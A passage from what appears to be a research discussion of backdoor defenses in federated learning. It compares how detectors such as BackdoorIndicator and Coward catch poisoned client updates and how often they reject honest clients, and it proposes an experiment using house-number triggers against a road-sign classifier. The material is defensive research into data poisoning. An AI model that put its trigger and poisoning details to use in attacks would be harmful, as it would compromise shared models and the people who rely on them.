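Even when the server used noise, which looks nothing like the attacker's images, it caught 90% of malicious updates, but the rejection rate for honest clients doubled. Li and colleagues found the same problem with BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10, which rejected 57% of honest updates when the server planted noise. Coward was less sensitive and rejected 13%. Resemblance to the clients' data therefore seems to matter more than resemblance to the attacker's, at least for avoiding the rejection of honest clients.

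When the trigger is a whole OOD input, whether the server's own unfamiliar data helps depends on how broad the backdoor is. If the backdoor covers only house numbers, the attacker's training on them would do little to preserve or erase what the server had planted on photographs of cats. If it extends to unfamiliar images in general, the server could use almost any set of them. Researchers could test this by using house numbers to poison a federation that trains a road-sign classifier, then giving the server house numbers in one run, cats in another and noise in a third. Each version also needs a run without an attacker, because a planted set that resembles road signs may change how many honest updates the server rejects.

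Until someone does this, a server that plants images has good reason to use a mixture. Objects that a car passes, such as house numbers and shop signs, are the most likely triggers, and they look more like road signs than noise does. A mixture shouldn't require many images, since BackdoorIndicator worked on CIFAR-10 with as few as 200. With 100, it caught 97% of malicious updates but rejected more than half of the honest ones.
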